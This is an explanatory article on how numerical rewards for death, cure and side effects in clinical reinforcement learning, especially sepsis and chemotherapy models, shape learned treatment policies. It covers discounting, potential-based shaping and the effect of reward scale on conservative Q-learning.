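# Numerical rewards for death and cure in clinical reinforcement learning, and how they shape learned treatment policies

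## How a treatment problem is turned into rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions from the numerical rewards that follow them. In principle it suits medicine well, because doctors treat most serious illness in steps, giving a dose, seeing how the patient responds, and choosing the next dose. But the method requires a number for everything that can happen to the patient, including death. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng trained such a program on simulated chemotherapy patients, assigning −60 to a death and +15 to a cure.

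The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. An outcome's reward weight is the number it receives relative to the other outcomes, and the death penalty is the negative number given for a death. Ten years after the cancer study, Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019) described figures like these as "somewhat arbitrary" in their survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, and added that it was unclear how changing them would affect the treatments a program recommends.

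### One patient on monthly chemotherapy

Suppose a patient with a tumour visits a clinic once a month for six months. At each visit her doctor measures the tumour's size and the harm the drug has done her so far (its toxicity). These two measurements are her *state*. The *action* is the dose for the coming month, from 0 (no drug) to 1 (the largest acceptable dose). A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions, such as "give 0.8 while the tumour is large, and drop to 0.3 if toxicity gets bad".

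Zhao and colleagues used roughly this set-up. Programs that work from real patients need a much longer description of the state. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) lists age and other demographics, vital signs and laboratory tests among the usual components.

At the end of each month the program receives a reward. Suppose that a shrinking tumour earns +5, worsening toxicity costs 5, and easing toxicity earns +5. (These three figures are only for illustration; the cure is worth +15 and the death −60, as in the cancer study.) The patient's course might then run like this:

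| Month | Dose | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Tumour shrinks, toxicity worsens | 0 |
| 2 | High | Tumour shrinks, toxicity holds steady | +5 |
| 3 | Low | Toxicity eases, tumour holds steady | +5 |
| 4 | Medium | Tumour disappears | +15 |

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over her course, which is 25 here. If she had died in month 4, the return would have been −50.

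Designers often shrink rewards that arrive later. They multiply each reward by the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 written γ, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the cure in month 4 counts for 10.9 when viewed from month 1, and a death in month 4 counts for −43.7. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains that a factor near 1 favours long-term results such as survival, while a factor near 0 favours quick ones such as a better blood pressure reading. Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1, so a death in the last month weighed as much as a death in the first.

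A *Q-value* is the expected return from giving a particular treatment now and following a stated policy afterwards. Say that a high dose this month eventually leads to a cure for 50% of patients like her and to death for 10%, while a low dose leads to a cure for 20% and death for 3%. Ignoring everything except cure and death, and with no discounting, the Q-values are:

- High dose: 0.50 × 15 − 0.10 × 60 = 1.5
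- Low dose: 0.20 × 15 − 0.03 × 60 = 1.2

The high dose has a slightly higher value. Changing the penalty for death to −100 lowers the value of the high dose to −2.5 and that of the low dose to 0, so the recommendation switches to the low dose even though the drug and the patient are the same.

In practice nobody gives the program those percentages, and it has to estimate the Q-values from experience. The cancer study did this with Q-learning, which in its textbook form keeps a running estimate for each pair of state *s* and action *a* and corrects it after every step:

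Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the patient's new state, and the "max" term is the highest Q-value of any action in that state. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest month. The learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old estimate in each update.

Suppose the current estimate for a high dose in our patient's state is 4, with α at 0.1 and γ at 1. If she has a good month (+5) and moves to a state whose best Q-value is 9, the target is 5 + 9 = 14. That is 10 above the current estimate, so the estimate rises by a tenth of 10, to 5. If she dies that month instead, there is no later state, so the target is −60 and the estimate drops from 4 to −2.4. One death moves the estimate more than six times as far as one good month does, purely because someone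 chose −60 as the reward for death.

Zhao and colleagues had to adapt this because tumour size and dose are continuous, so a table can't list every combination. They fitted a regression to data from 1,000 simulated patients, starting with the last month, which has no later rewards to estimate, and working back to the first.

### Why the learning happens on old records

The estimates in the table version of Q-learning are proven to converge on the right values if the program tries every action in every state infinitely many times, as a survey by Yu and colleagues explains. A program that plays a board game can come close to this, but one that treats cancer can't, because some of those actions in some of those states would kill people. Engineers can stand a fallen robot back up, as the survey points out, but doctors can't bring back a patient who has had a fatal dose.

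Most medical work therefore uses *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from existing records and never tries a treatment on anyone. Yunfan Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, gives the same reason for this approach, that unsafe exploration is unacceptable. The alternative is to simulate the patients, which is common in cancer research. Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology*, describe simulated data and retrospective records as the usual choices in their field.

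Doctors never gave some treatments to certain kinds of patients, so old records don't show how those patients would have responded. Learning algorithms tend to overestimate the return from these unseen combinations of state and treatment, an error described in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021). Doctors also treat their sickest patients differently, for reasons that the records only partly capture, so a treatment can look harmful because of who received it. Both problems also affect off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have done.

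### Sepsis, the standard test case

Researchers in this field often study sepsis, which is organ damage caused by the body's own response to an infection. Alongside antibiotics, patients often need intravenous fluids to fill the circulation and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Every few hours, clinicians face the hard decision of how much of each to give and when to change it. Yunfan Zhao attributes researchers' interest in sepsis to this sequence of decisions, the high stakes, and the large sets of records available.

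The best known of those sets is MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Older studies mostly used its third version, MIMIC-III, and newer ones use MIMIC-IV. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) has a typical recent set-up. It divides 25,370 intensive-care stays into four-hour steps, from at most 24 hours before the diagnosis of sepsis to 48 hours after it, so each patient contributes up to 18 decisions. The state has 48 variables, and each action combines one of five fluid dose levels with one of five vasopressor dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, August 2026) uses the same database for a different treatment,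 learning steroid dosing in steps of a full day.

Many reward functions for sepsis treatment use two measurements of the patient's condition, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score and blood lactate. SOFA scores six organ systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 to 4 each, so the worst possible total is 24. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment (2026)* sets a safety limit of 8.5 millimoles per litre for lactate, on the grounds that the risk of death climbs steadily as lactate rises.

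### Terminal and intermediate rewards

The simplest sepsis reward function has a single *terminal reward*, given once, when the patient's course ends in survival or death. Riachi and colleagues report that a 2018 system by Komorowski and colleagues gave +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99. Over 18 steps, that factor shrinks the penalty for death from −100 to about −83. A factor of 0.9 would shrink it to −15, so a published death penalty can't be interpreted without its discount factor.

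This design is attractive because survival is what everyone wants, but it gives the program only one informative number for up to 18 decisions. When a patient dies, it is hard to work out which dose was to blame. Yu and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and they consider it worse in medicine than elsewhere because the delays before treatments take effect vary so much. Riachi and colleagues add that learning from such sparse rewards requires more patients and makes off-policy estimates noisier. A reward for survival alone also leaves out secondary aims such as a shorter stay.

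So designers add *intermediate rewards*, which arrive during care. The simplest kind is in *TECM (2025)*, a study of heparin for surgical sepsis, where the reward at each step is the fall in the SOFA score since the step before. A more elaborate version, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, still turns up in 2026 in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*. It adds together:

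- a penalty if the SOFA score is above zero and has not moved;
- a penalty in proportion to any rise in the SOFA score (and a reward for a fall);
- a penalty for a rise in lactate, passed through a function that flattens out, so that even a huge jump in lactate costs only a fixed maximum.

The terminal reward is +15 or −15. The flattening is meant to keep the intermediate rewards from outweighing it, which can happen because small rewards add up over many steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of blood pressure during surgery, gives a terminal reward of +15 if the patient avoids kidney injury and −15 if not, and it subtracts 1.75 for each step with low blood pressure. Nine such steps subtract 15.75 before discounting, more than the +15 for avoiding kidney injury.

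Researchers now treat all these designs as standard options. *medR (2026)* compares its method with a terminal reward alone, a SOFA reward alone, and a weighted mixture, and calls the mixture the state of the art among hand-made designs. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning (2026)* bases its reward on SOFA because it considers a purely terminal outcome less suitable for judging treatment step by step. Tan and colleagues argue that hand-made intermediate rewards introduce rough assumptions and often lead to inconsistent policies.

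It can be hard to tell why a learned policy gives bad advice. An early sepsis program by Raghu and colleagues recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for the most severely ill patients, nearly the opposite of what doctors do. They suspected that the data held too few severe cases. Riachi and colleagues cite a fuller explanation from Gottesman and colleagues. Doctors treat severe sepsis aggressively, so in the records aggressive treatment nearly always appears together with high SOFA scores and the penalties attached to them. The records include hardly any severe patients who were left untreated, so the program had little evidence of how much worse they would do. If that's right, the reward function and the gaps in the data together produced the bad advice, and better reward weights alone might not have fixed it.

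### Wrong weights and wrong measures

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the reward function favours and what patients and clinicians want. *Expectation Alignment (2024)* defines a reward function as misspecified when the resulting policy fails to meet the user's expectations. On this view, −60 is wrong if it leads to treatments that the people concerned would reject, which nobody can tell from the number alone.

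In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort such mismatches by their source. In *misweighting*, the reward function includes the right outcomes but gets their relative importance wrong. For example, a cancer program might count death, cure and toxicity but penalize toxicity too little. In *ontological* misspecification, the reward function uses a different measure in place of the desired outcome. Using SOFA in place of survival may be an example, as may using length of stay in place of recovery, which Yunfan Zhao warns can reward sending patients home too soon. A third category covers reward functions that measure the right thing over too narrow a range. A medical example would be counting only deaths in intensive care when deaths within 90 days are what matters, though this is also close to using a proxy.

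The researchers then tested nine deliberately faulty reward functions in simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and insulin dosing for diabetes. They trained each program on a faulty reward and scored it on the true one. Substitute measures led to policies with low true reward in three cases out of four, while wrong weights did so in only one out of four. In one of the cases where wrong weights seemed harmless, the Atari game, longer training eventually lowered the true score. This is too little evidence to conclude that weights matter less in medicine. There were only nine hand-built cases, the researchers chose the size of the error in each, and the only case about treating an individual patient, insulin dosing, involved a substitute measure.

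The two faults often occur together, because a SOFA term added to a survival reward is a proxy that also needs a weight. Researchers can check the proxy against data, for instance by testing whether patients whose SOFA scores fall survive more often. But choosing a weight, such as how many months of nausea to set against one death, requires a judgement about what matters that hospital data can't settle. The dispute over −60 and +15 is mostly of this kind. Yunfan Zhao argues that studies should therefore make the effect of changing the weights a primary analysis. If small changes produce a qualitatively different policy, he writes, the result reveals a specification problem and does not identify the best policy.

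## Which changes to the numbers change the best treatment

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which treatment is best. If a designer multiplies them all by 10, every patient's return and every Q-value become ten times as large, so the same treatment still has the highest Q-value. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe this as familiar from utility theory, the branch of economics that puts numbers on how much people value outcomes.

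The terminal rewards in sepsis research therefore differ less than they seem to. Komorowski and colleagues used +100 for survival and −100 for death, and Raghu and colleagues used +15 and −15. In *Precision medicine as a control problem* (2018), Petersen, Yang and colleagues used +250 and −250 for simulated sepsis patients, whom their program treated by raising or lowering immune signalling proteins. If all three programs based their rewards on survival alone and discounted at the same rate, they would have the same reward function in different units. Tan and colleagues write the survival-only reward in their comparison as +R and −R, where R is a positive constant.

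If every course of treatment ends in either cure or death and there is no discounting, a larger penalty for death does not change the best treatment. With +15 for cure, −60 for death and a probability *p* of cure, the expected return is 15p − 60(1 − p) = 75p − 60. This rises with *p*, so the best treatment is the one with the best chance of cure. A penalty of −600 gives 615p − 600 and the same best treatment. The size of the penalty for death matters only when the return also depends on something else, such as a third outcome, a side effect, a penalty for using a drug, or time.

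The multiplication also has to apply to every reward. Petersen and colleagues penalized their program for drug use and added a term for changes in tissue damage, tuning both to about a hundredth of the size of the terminal reward. If someone cut the terminal reward from ±250 to ±2.5 and left the other terms alone, the total penalty for three steps of ordinary drug use would be larger than the penalty for a death.

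Squashing rewards into a fixed range is riskier than multiplying them. Tan and colleagues pass each step's reward through a hyperbolic tangent, a function that flattens out towards 1 and −1. As they note, this preserves the order of individual rewards, but it can reverse the order of two patients' returns. For example, a patient with rewards of 3 and 0 has a higher total than a patient with rewards of 1.2 and 1.2 (3 against 2.4). After squashing, the first patient's total is about 1.0 and the second's is about 1.7.

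### How much risk of death a cure is worth

Now add a third outcome, in which the patient is neither cured nor dead at the end of treatment, and give it a reward of 0. A cure is still worth +15 and a death costs D. Consider a drastic treatment that cures with probability *p* and otherwise kills. It beats the certainty of "neither" when

15p − D(1 − p) > 0, which means p > D / (D + 15).

This formula turns a death penalty into a statement that a doctor or patient could disagree with:

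| Death penalty D | Chance of cure needed | Highest acceptable risk of death | Cures that offset one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.50 | 50% | 1 |
| 60 | 0.80 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 13% | 6.7 |
| 600 | 0.976 | 2.4% | 40 |
| 6,000 | 0.9975 | 0.25% | 400 |

The last column also applies to real choices, which are rarely this stark. Switching treatments is worthwhile when the extra chance of cure divided by the extra risk of death is greater than D/15, the reward function's *exchange rate* between death and cure.

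The earlier example compared a high dose (50% cured, 10% dead) with a low dose (20% cured, 3% dead). The high dose adds 30 percentage points of cure and 7 of death, a ratio of about 4.3, so the recommendation switches to the low dose when D reaches 4.3 × 15, or about 64. A penalty of −60 is just short of that threshold and still favors the high dose. If giving no drug is also an option, with 5% cured and 2% dead within the six months, the low dose is best when D is between about 64 and 225, and no drug is best above that.

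Raising D, the penalty for death, from 60 to 70 changes this patient's recommended dose completely, but raising it further to 220 doesn't change it again. Other patients have different odds, so their recommendations switch at different values of D. The effect of changing D on a whole population therefore depends on how many patients have a switching point between the old and new values, which can't be determined from the reward function alone.

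The 0 for "neither" is a judgement too. If living on with a tumour is worth +5, the drastic treatment has to beat 5 instead of 0, and at D = 60 the required chance of cure rises from 0.80 to 0.87. When each course ends in exactly one of the three outcomes, and discounting plays no part, the scale can be shifted and stretched until death is 0 and cure is 1. The cancer study's −60, 0 and +15 then become 0, 0.8 and 1. In other words, those numbers treat surviving uncured as 80% as good as a cure. (The study's full reward function also pays for changes in tumour size and toxicity, which a later section covers.)

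In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if a person's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes such that the person always picks the gamble with the highest average. Those numbers are fixed except for the choice of unit and zero, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Health economists use the same idea in an interview method called the standard gamble. A program that maximizes expected return also chooses this way, so its choices follow some rules that real patients may reject. For example, it counts a rise in the risk of death from 0% to 1% as exactly as bad as a rise from 50% to 51%.

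One of the conditions is that even the worst outcome is worth risking for something better if the risk is small enough. An unbounded penalty for death breaks this condition. As D grows, the chance of cure needed in the table climbs towards 1, and in the limit any added risk of death outweighs any benefit. The program would then choose whichever option had the lowest risk of death and use everything else only to break ties. It would still treat people, because leaving them untreated also has risks. But it would withhold a painkiller that added a one-in-a-million risk of death, even if the patient then spent months in severe pain. Most people who have an anaesthetic for a hip replacement accept a small risk of death to relieve their pain.

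An infinite penalty for death would give every treatment with any risk of death an expected return of minus infinity, so those treatments couldn't be compared. The usual definitions, set out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), also rule out an infinite penalty because they require rewards to be bounded. Designers who want survival to come first without exception can set a hard limit on the risk of death instead.

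The same arithmetic applies to pain. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained one program to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge, weighting death ten times as heavily as pain. Their pain term runs from 0 (no pain all stay) to 1 (the worst possible pain all stay). They explain that if death has a higher weight than pain, a death outweighs any possible improvement in pain. That is correct for a certain death, but doctors usually weigh small risks of death. At ten to one, ignoring discounting, reducing a patient's pain from the worst possible to none justifies increasing the risk of death by up to 10 percentage points.

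### When dying early scores better

So far the outcomes have arrived once, at the end. Rewards that arrive every month bring in a different problem, because death stops them.

Suppose each month with bad side effects has a reward of −10, and death has a reward of −D and ends the patient's course. A patient who dies at once has a return of −D, while a patient who lives through *n* bad months and ends up stable but uncured has a return of −10n. Once 10n exceeds D, the patient who died has the higher return. At D = 60, this happens in the seventh month, or in the eighth if the survivor is eventually cured for a reward of +15.

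A larger death penalty fixes this only for patients who could survive. At D = 600, survival would have to involve more than 60 bad months before an immediate death scored better. A patient who will die whatever happens has a return of −D if she dies now and −10n − D if she dies after *n* bad months, so the earlier death scores better by 10n for any value of D. In a cancer program that also treats terminal patients, this would reward shortening their lives. Some patients would rather have a shorter life with less suffering, so the result isn't automatically wrong, but a designer who picked −10 for a month of nausea probably didn't intend to make that choice for them.

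Discounting weakens this effect because it shrinks the penalty for a postponed death. With a discount factor γ, the later death scores better when the penalty for death, D, is greater than 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a γ of 0.9 and 1,000 for a γ of 0.99. At a γ of 1, which Zhao and colleagues used in the cancer study, no finite penalty makes the later death score better.

A designer might instead add 10 to every month's reward so that a bad month scores 0. This stops the program from gaining by an early death, but it can also change the best treatment because longer courses gain more in total. The patient in the first section's table was cured in month 4 with a return of 25, while another patient might linger uncured for a year with a return of 0. If a cure ends the course, adding 10 a month raises these returns to 65 and 120, so the program now scores higher by leaving patients uncured.

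Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the best treatment if all patients' courses have the same number of steps, because every return rises by the same amount. The same is true if the process never ends. In medicine, courses nearly always differ in length, partly because treatment affects how long they last.

Petersen and colleagues saw something like the lingering patient during training. Each simulated course ended in healing (+250), death (−250) or a cut-off after 1,000 steps, which carried no terminal reward. The program first learned to keep patients alive without healing them. Courses lengthened to the full 1,000 steps, while the rates of healing and death both fell almost to zero. After about 1,000 simulated patients, the program began to heal them, and courses shortened to around 500 steps. The final policy healed every patient of the type it had trained on.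 If the researchers had stopped training early, or if healing had been harder to discover, the final policy might have kept patients alive without healing them.

Romero-Hernández and Camara avoid the problem by dividing each hour's pain penalty by the length of the stay. The total penalty then equals the average pain and can't exceed its maximum weight, however long the patient stays. Again ignoring discounting, a death penalty of ten times that weight always makes death score worse than survival, and a patient who dies after 200 painful hours scores no lower than one who dies after 20. One small oddity is that adding comfortable days to the end of a stay improves the score, because it lowers the average without relieving any of the earlier pain.

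### Discounting changes the price of a death

By shrinking distant penalties, a discount factor also changes the exchange rate, because benefits and harms often arrive at different times.

Suppose a cancer drug can cure within a month but can also damage the heart and cause death a year later. If γ is 0.9 per month, the twelve-month delay reduces the penalty for death from 60 to about 17. The chance of cure needed to justify the drug then drops from 0.80 to 0.53, nearly the same as if the designer had chosen +15 for cure and −15 for death. If γ is 0.99 per month, it drops only to 0.78.

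A discount of 0.99 per step can have a mild or severe effect, depending on the number of steps. Romero-Hernández and Camara also use 0.99, but their steps last an hour. At admission for a 100-hour stay, the death penalty therefore counts for only 37% of its nominal value. The pain penalties shrink less because they are spread over the whole stay. The nominal ratio of ten to one between death and the worst possible pain becomes about 5.8 to one. For a ten-day stay it is about 2.4 to one, and removing the worst possible pain would then justify about 42 percentage points of extra risk of death instead of 10. These are calculations from the published formula, and the policy makes a new decision every hour, so the ratio recovers as the end of the stay approaches. Early in a long stay, though, the policy chooses doses using a ratio very different from the one the designers specified.

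Discounting also makes a survival bonus worth more the sooner it arrives. Suppose a sepsis program gives +100 for survival or −100 for death at the last recorded step, with four-hour steps and a discount factor of 0.99. A treatment plan that ends the stay after 18 steps with 95% survival has a starting value of 84.3 × (0.95 − 0.05), or 75.9. A plan that ends the stay after 6 steps has about the same value with only 90% survival. The program would therefore rate the two plans equally, although the shorter one results in about five more deaths per 100 patients in exchange for finishing two days earlier.

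For patients who are more likely to die than survive, discounting favours delaying the outcome, because their expected terminal reward is negative and postponing it raises the return. The same discount factor favours quick endings for patients with good prospects. This may have contributed to the stalling in Petersen and colleagues' simulation, where a γ of 0.99 reduced the 250-point penalty for a death 500 steps away to less than 2 points.

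The earlier result about lopsided numbers no longer holds with discounting. Without discounting, a program whose rewards depend only on survival has the same best policy whether it uses +1 for survival and 0 for death, 0 and −1, or +1 and −1. With discounting, +1 and 0 always favours finishing sooner, 0 and −1 always favours finishing later, and +1 and −1 favours one or the other depending on the patient's chances of survival. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant still doesn't change the best policy, but adding a constant to both can.

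### Intermediate rewards that leave the best policy alone

Intermediate rewards help a program to learn, but they can also give it something else to pursue. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a well-known 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward each time it headed the right way. Similarly, a medical program that receives +5 whenever toxicity eases and loses nothing when it worsens could raise and lower the dose repeatedly.

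Ng and colleagues found a form of reward that rules this out. The designer picks any function of the patient's state, called a *potential* and written Φ(s), to indicate roughly how well a patient in that state is doing. Each time the patient goes from state *s* to state *s′*, the program receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding this to the original rewards leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. Over three steps, with each reward discounted to the start, they are:

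- step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term in each line cancels the second term in the next. This leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after *T* steps. If the potential is zero once the patient's course has ended, only −Φ(s₀) is left. This term depends on how ill the patient was at the start, which no treatment can change. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, as well as optimal ones staying optimal.

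For an illustration, let the potential be minus the SOFA score, so that sicker patients have lower potentials, and set γ to 1. Two patients start with a SOFA score of 10:

| Outcome | SOFA scores | Extra rewards during care | Extra reward at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 10, 8, 9, 5 | +2, −1, +4 | +5 | 10 |
| Dies | 10, 12, 15 | −2, −3 | +15 | 10 |

The extra rewards reflect whether each patient is improving or deteriorating, but they cancel by the end, so the two patients' totals differ only by the terminal reward. For them to cancel, the patient who dies must receive +15 at the moment of death. This only offsets that patient's earlier penalties, but it looks perverse, and a designer could easily leave it out.

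*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains why the final subtraction of the potential matters. Each step normally subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one. Without a final subtraction, the survivor's extra rewards total +5 and the other patient's total −5, so the final SOFA score becomes part of the objective, with a weight that nobody deliberately chose. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) uses the formula above to show that a cut-off after a fixed number of steps has the same effect, because the leftover term depends on the last state, which depends on the policy.

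Some researchers deliberately leave the final potential in place even though it can change the best policy, as in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023). If the potential is repaid at the end and the only real reward is for reaching a goal, every course that falls short has the same return, however close it came. In sepsis, every course ends in survival or death, so there is always some real reward to learn from and less reason to keep the final potential.

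Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the problem. Bahrpeyma cautions that, although no other form is safe for every possible illness and drug, a reward of another form may still do no damage in a particular case. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of changes to a reward function that preserve the best policies.

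By this test, most of the hand-made sepsis rewards carry no guarantee. Riachi and colleagues point out that the intermediate rewards of Raghu and colleagues don't have the required form, and going through the three terms shows why:

- The SOFA change is a difference in potential, but only if γ is 1 and the final repayment is there. The simpler reward in *TECM*, which consists of the fall in the SOFA score alone, has the same limitation.
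- The penalty for a SOFA score that hasn't moved is a charge per step, like the bad months above, so a long stable stay costs more than a short one.
- The lactate term doesn't cancel, because of its flattening. If lactate jumps by 4 in one step, the penalty is about 1 unit. If it then falls by 1 in each of the next four steps, the rewards add up to about 3 units. The patient is back where she started and the program is 2 units ahead.

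In theory, the lactate loop is the same problem as the bicycle's circle. A program trained on hospital records may never learn the loop, because few patients' lactate follows that pattern and the drugs control lactate only loosely.

Riachi and colleagues raise a similar objection to a 2018 program by Peng and colleagues, which earned rewards when a patient's predicted risk of death fell. The prediction came from records of how doctors had treated people, so it could be wrong for patients on the new policy. If the rewards had been potential-based, errors in the prediction wouldn't have changed which policy was best, because the theorem holds for any function of the state, even an inaccurate one. Riachi and colleagues suggest using a patient's risk of death as a potential.

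Petersen and colleagues set out to use the theorem, with tissue damage as a negative potential, but departed from it in two places. First, they set γ to 1 in the extra reward while keeping 0.99 for the learning. They did this because, when potentials are negative and γ is below 1, a slight worsening can earn a positive reward. If damage goes from 50% to 50.4%, for example, the formula gives 0.99 × (−0.504) + 0.5, which is just above zero. But with two different values of γ, the extra rewards no longer cancel completely, which leaves a small penalty at every step in proportion to the damage. If damage is measured as a fraction, a patient held at 50% indefinitely would lose about 50 points after discounting, a fifth of the death penalty. Second, they gave no extra reward on the last step. Both departures penalize damage, so they probably push the program in the direction its designers wanted,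 but the guarantee they cite no longer applies.

Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora that helps explain why adding a potential-based reward doesn't change the best treatment. In the table version of Q-learning, adding this reward has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and starting the Q-values at the potential, Φ(s), instead of zero, provided that the program picks its actions by comparing Q-values within a state. The potential is thus a first guess about how patients will do, which experience then corrects. A doctor's knowledge that high lactate is dangerous can go into the potential without changing how bad death is rated relative to other outcomes.

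The guarantee covers the best policy, which a program with limited data may not find. Bahrpeyma reports that programs based on neural networks learned measurably better when Müller and Kudenko added a constant to the potential, although in theory this should make no difference.

### Learning algorithms can react to harmless changes

Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change which treatment is best, but it can change which treatment a program learns to recommend.

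The main cause is the caution that designers build into offline learning. Because programs overestimate treatments that rarely appear in the records, many designers use conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. Ordinary training adjusts the Q-values to reduce their squared prediction errors. Conservative Q-learning adds a second term that lowers the Q-values of treatments that have high Q-values but rarely appear in the records, and raises those of treatments the doctors gave. A coefficient, α, sets the weight of the second term.

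The two terms scale differently with the rewards. If all rewards become ten times as large, the squared errors become a hundred times as large, while the gaps between Q-values that the second term acts on grow only about tenfold. With α fixed, larger rewards therefore give the second term, which adds caution, less weight relative to the squared errors.

As a simplified example, suppose the caution term subtracts about 0.5 from the Q-value of a rarely used treatment. With terminal rewards of ±15, the rare treatment might have a Q-value of 9 and the usual one 6. The deduction lowers the rare treatment's value to 8.5, so the program still recommends it. If the terminal rewards are ±1 instead, with the same patients, records and designer's goals, the Q-values are 0.6 and 0.4. The deduction then lowers the rare treatment's value to 0.1, and the program recommends the usual one.

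This complicates comparisons between reward functions. Tan and colleagues trained a policy on each of several rewards with the same algorithm and α fixed at 0.5, so that any differences between the policies would come from the rewards. But the rewards differ in shape and range. One gives a number between −1 and 1 at every step, while another is zero until the final ±R. Unless the resulting Q-values are of similar size, the same α makes some policies more cautious than others, which may account for part of the difference between them. Repeating the comparison at several values of α, or with the rewards rescaled so that the Q-values have the same average size, would show how large that part is.

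Other settings can have similar side effects. Riachi and colleagues describe a 2018 program by Raghu and colleagues that stayed close to doctors' decisions because its designers chose a small learning rate. In the simplest version of this training, each update is the learning rate times a quantity that grows with the rewards, so making the rewards ten times larger would cancel the effect of making the learning rate ten times smaller. Romero-Hernández and Camara cap the size of each update, and such a cap takes effect more often when rewards are large.

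Romero-Hernández and Camara remove the dependence on reward scale from the main part of their method. They train their program both to choose doses with high Q-values and to stay close to the doses that doctors gave. Before combining these two goals, they divide the Q-values by their average absolute size. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes both the Q-values and this average ten times as large, so the balance between the goals does not change.

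Dividing by the average doesn't protect against a shift in the zero point. Suppose two doses have Q-values of 1 and −1. Their average absolute size is 1, so after the division they still differ by 2. If every patient's return drops by 9, the better dose stays the same, but the Q-values become −8 and −10. Their average size is then 9 and the difference after division is about 0.2, so the program will imitate the doctors much more closely. A heavier death penalty can have the same effect, because it makes the Q-values of very ill patients large and negative whatever dose they receive. This raises the average size and shrinks every other difference, including differences in pain between patients who were never likely to die.

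## The numbers published systems have used, and the reasons given

Published programs for treating sepsis give from 1 to 1,000 points for survival. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used +1 for survival and −1 for death, while *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used +25 and −25. *Preparing for the next pandemic* (Cockrell, Larie and An, 2022) used +1,000 and −1,000 for simulated patients, four times the figures Petersen and colleagues had used with the same simulator. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best treatment unchanged, so the weight a program gives to preventing death depends on how the death penalty compares with the other rewards and on which deaths it covers, rather than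 on its size alone.

Some designers reused an existing value for death or based rewards on something else. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) used the ±15 from Raghu and colleagues. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) rewarded reductions in the predicted risk of death instead of giving death a fixed value. In cancer care, *A clinical decision support system for AI-assisted decision-making in response-adaptive radiotherapy (ARCliDS)* (Niraula, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to adjust radiation doses by weighing tumour control against damage to healthy tissue.

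| System | Disease | Death | Survival or cure | Other terms | Reason for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2009 | Cancer (simulated) | −60 | +15 | Tumour size, toxicity | "Somewhat arbitrary", according to a later survey |
| Raghu and colleagues, 2017 | Sepsis | −15 | +15 | SOFA, lactate | Clinical measures of severity |
| Komorowski and colleagues, 2018 | Sepsis | −100 | +100 | None | The aim is survival at 90 days |
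| Peng and colleagues, 2019 | Sepsis | No fixed value | No fixed value | Change in the log-odds of death | Deaths come too late to learn from or evaluate reliably |
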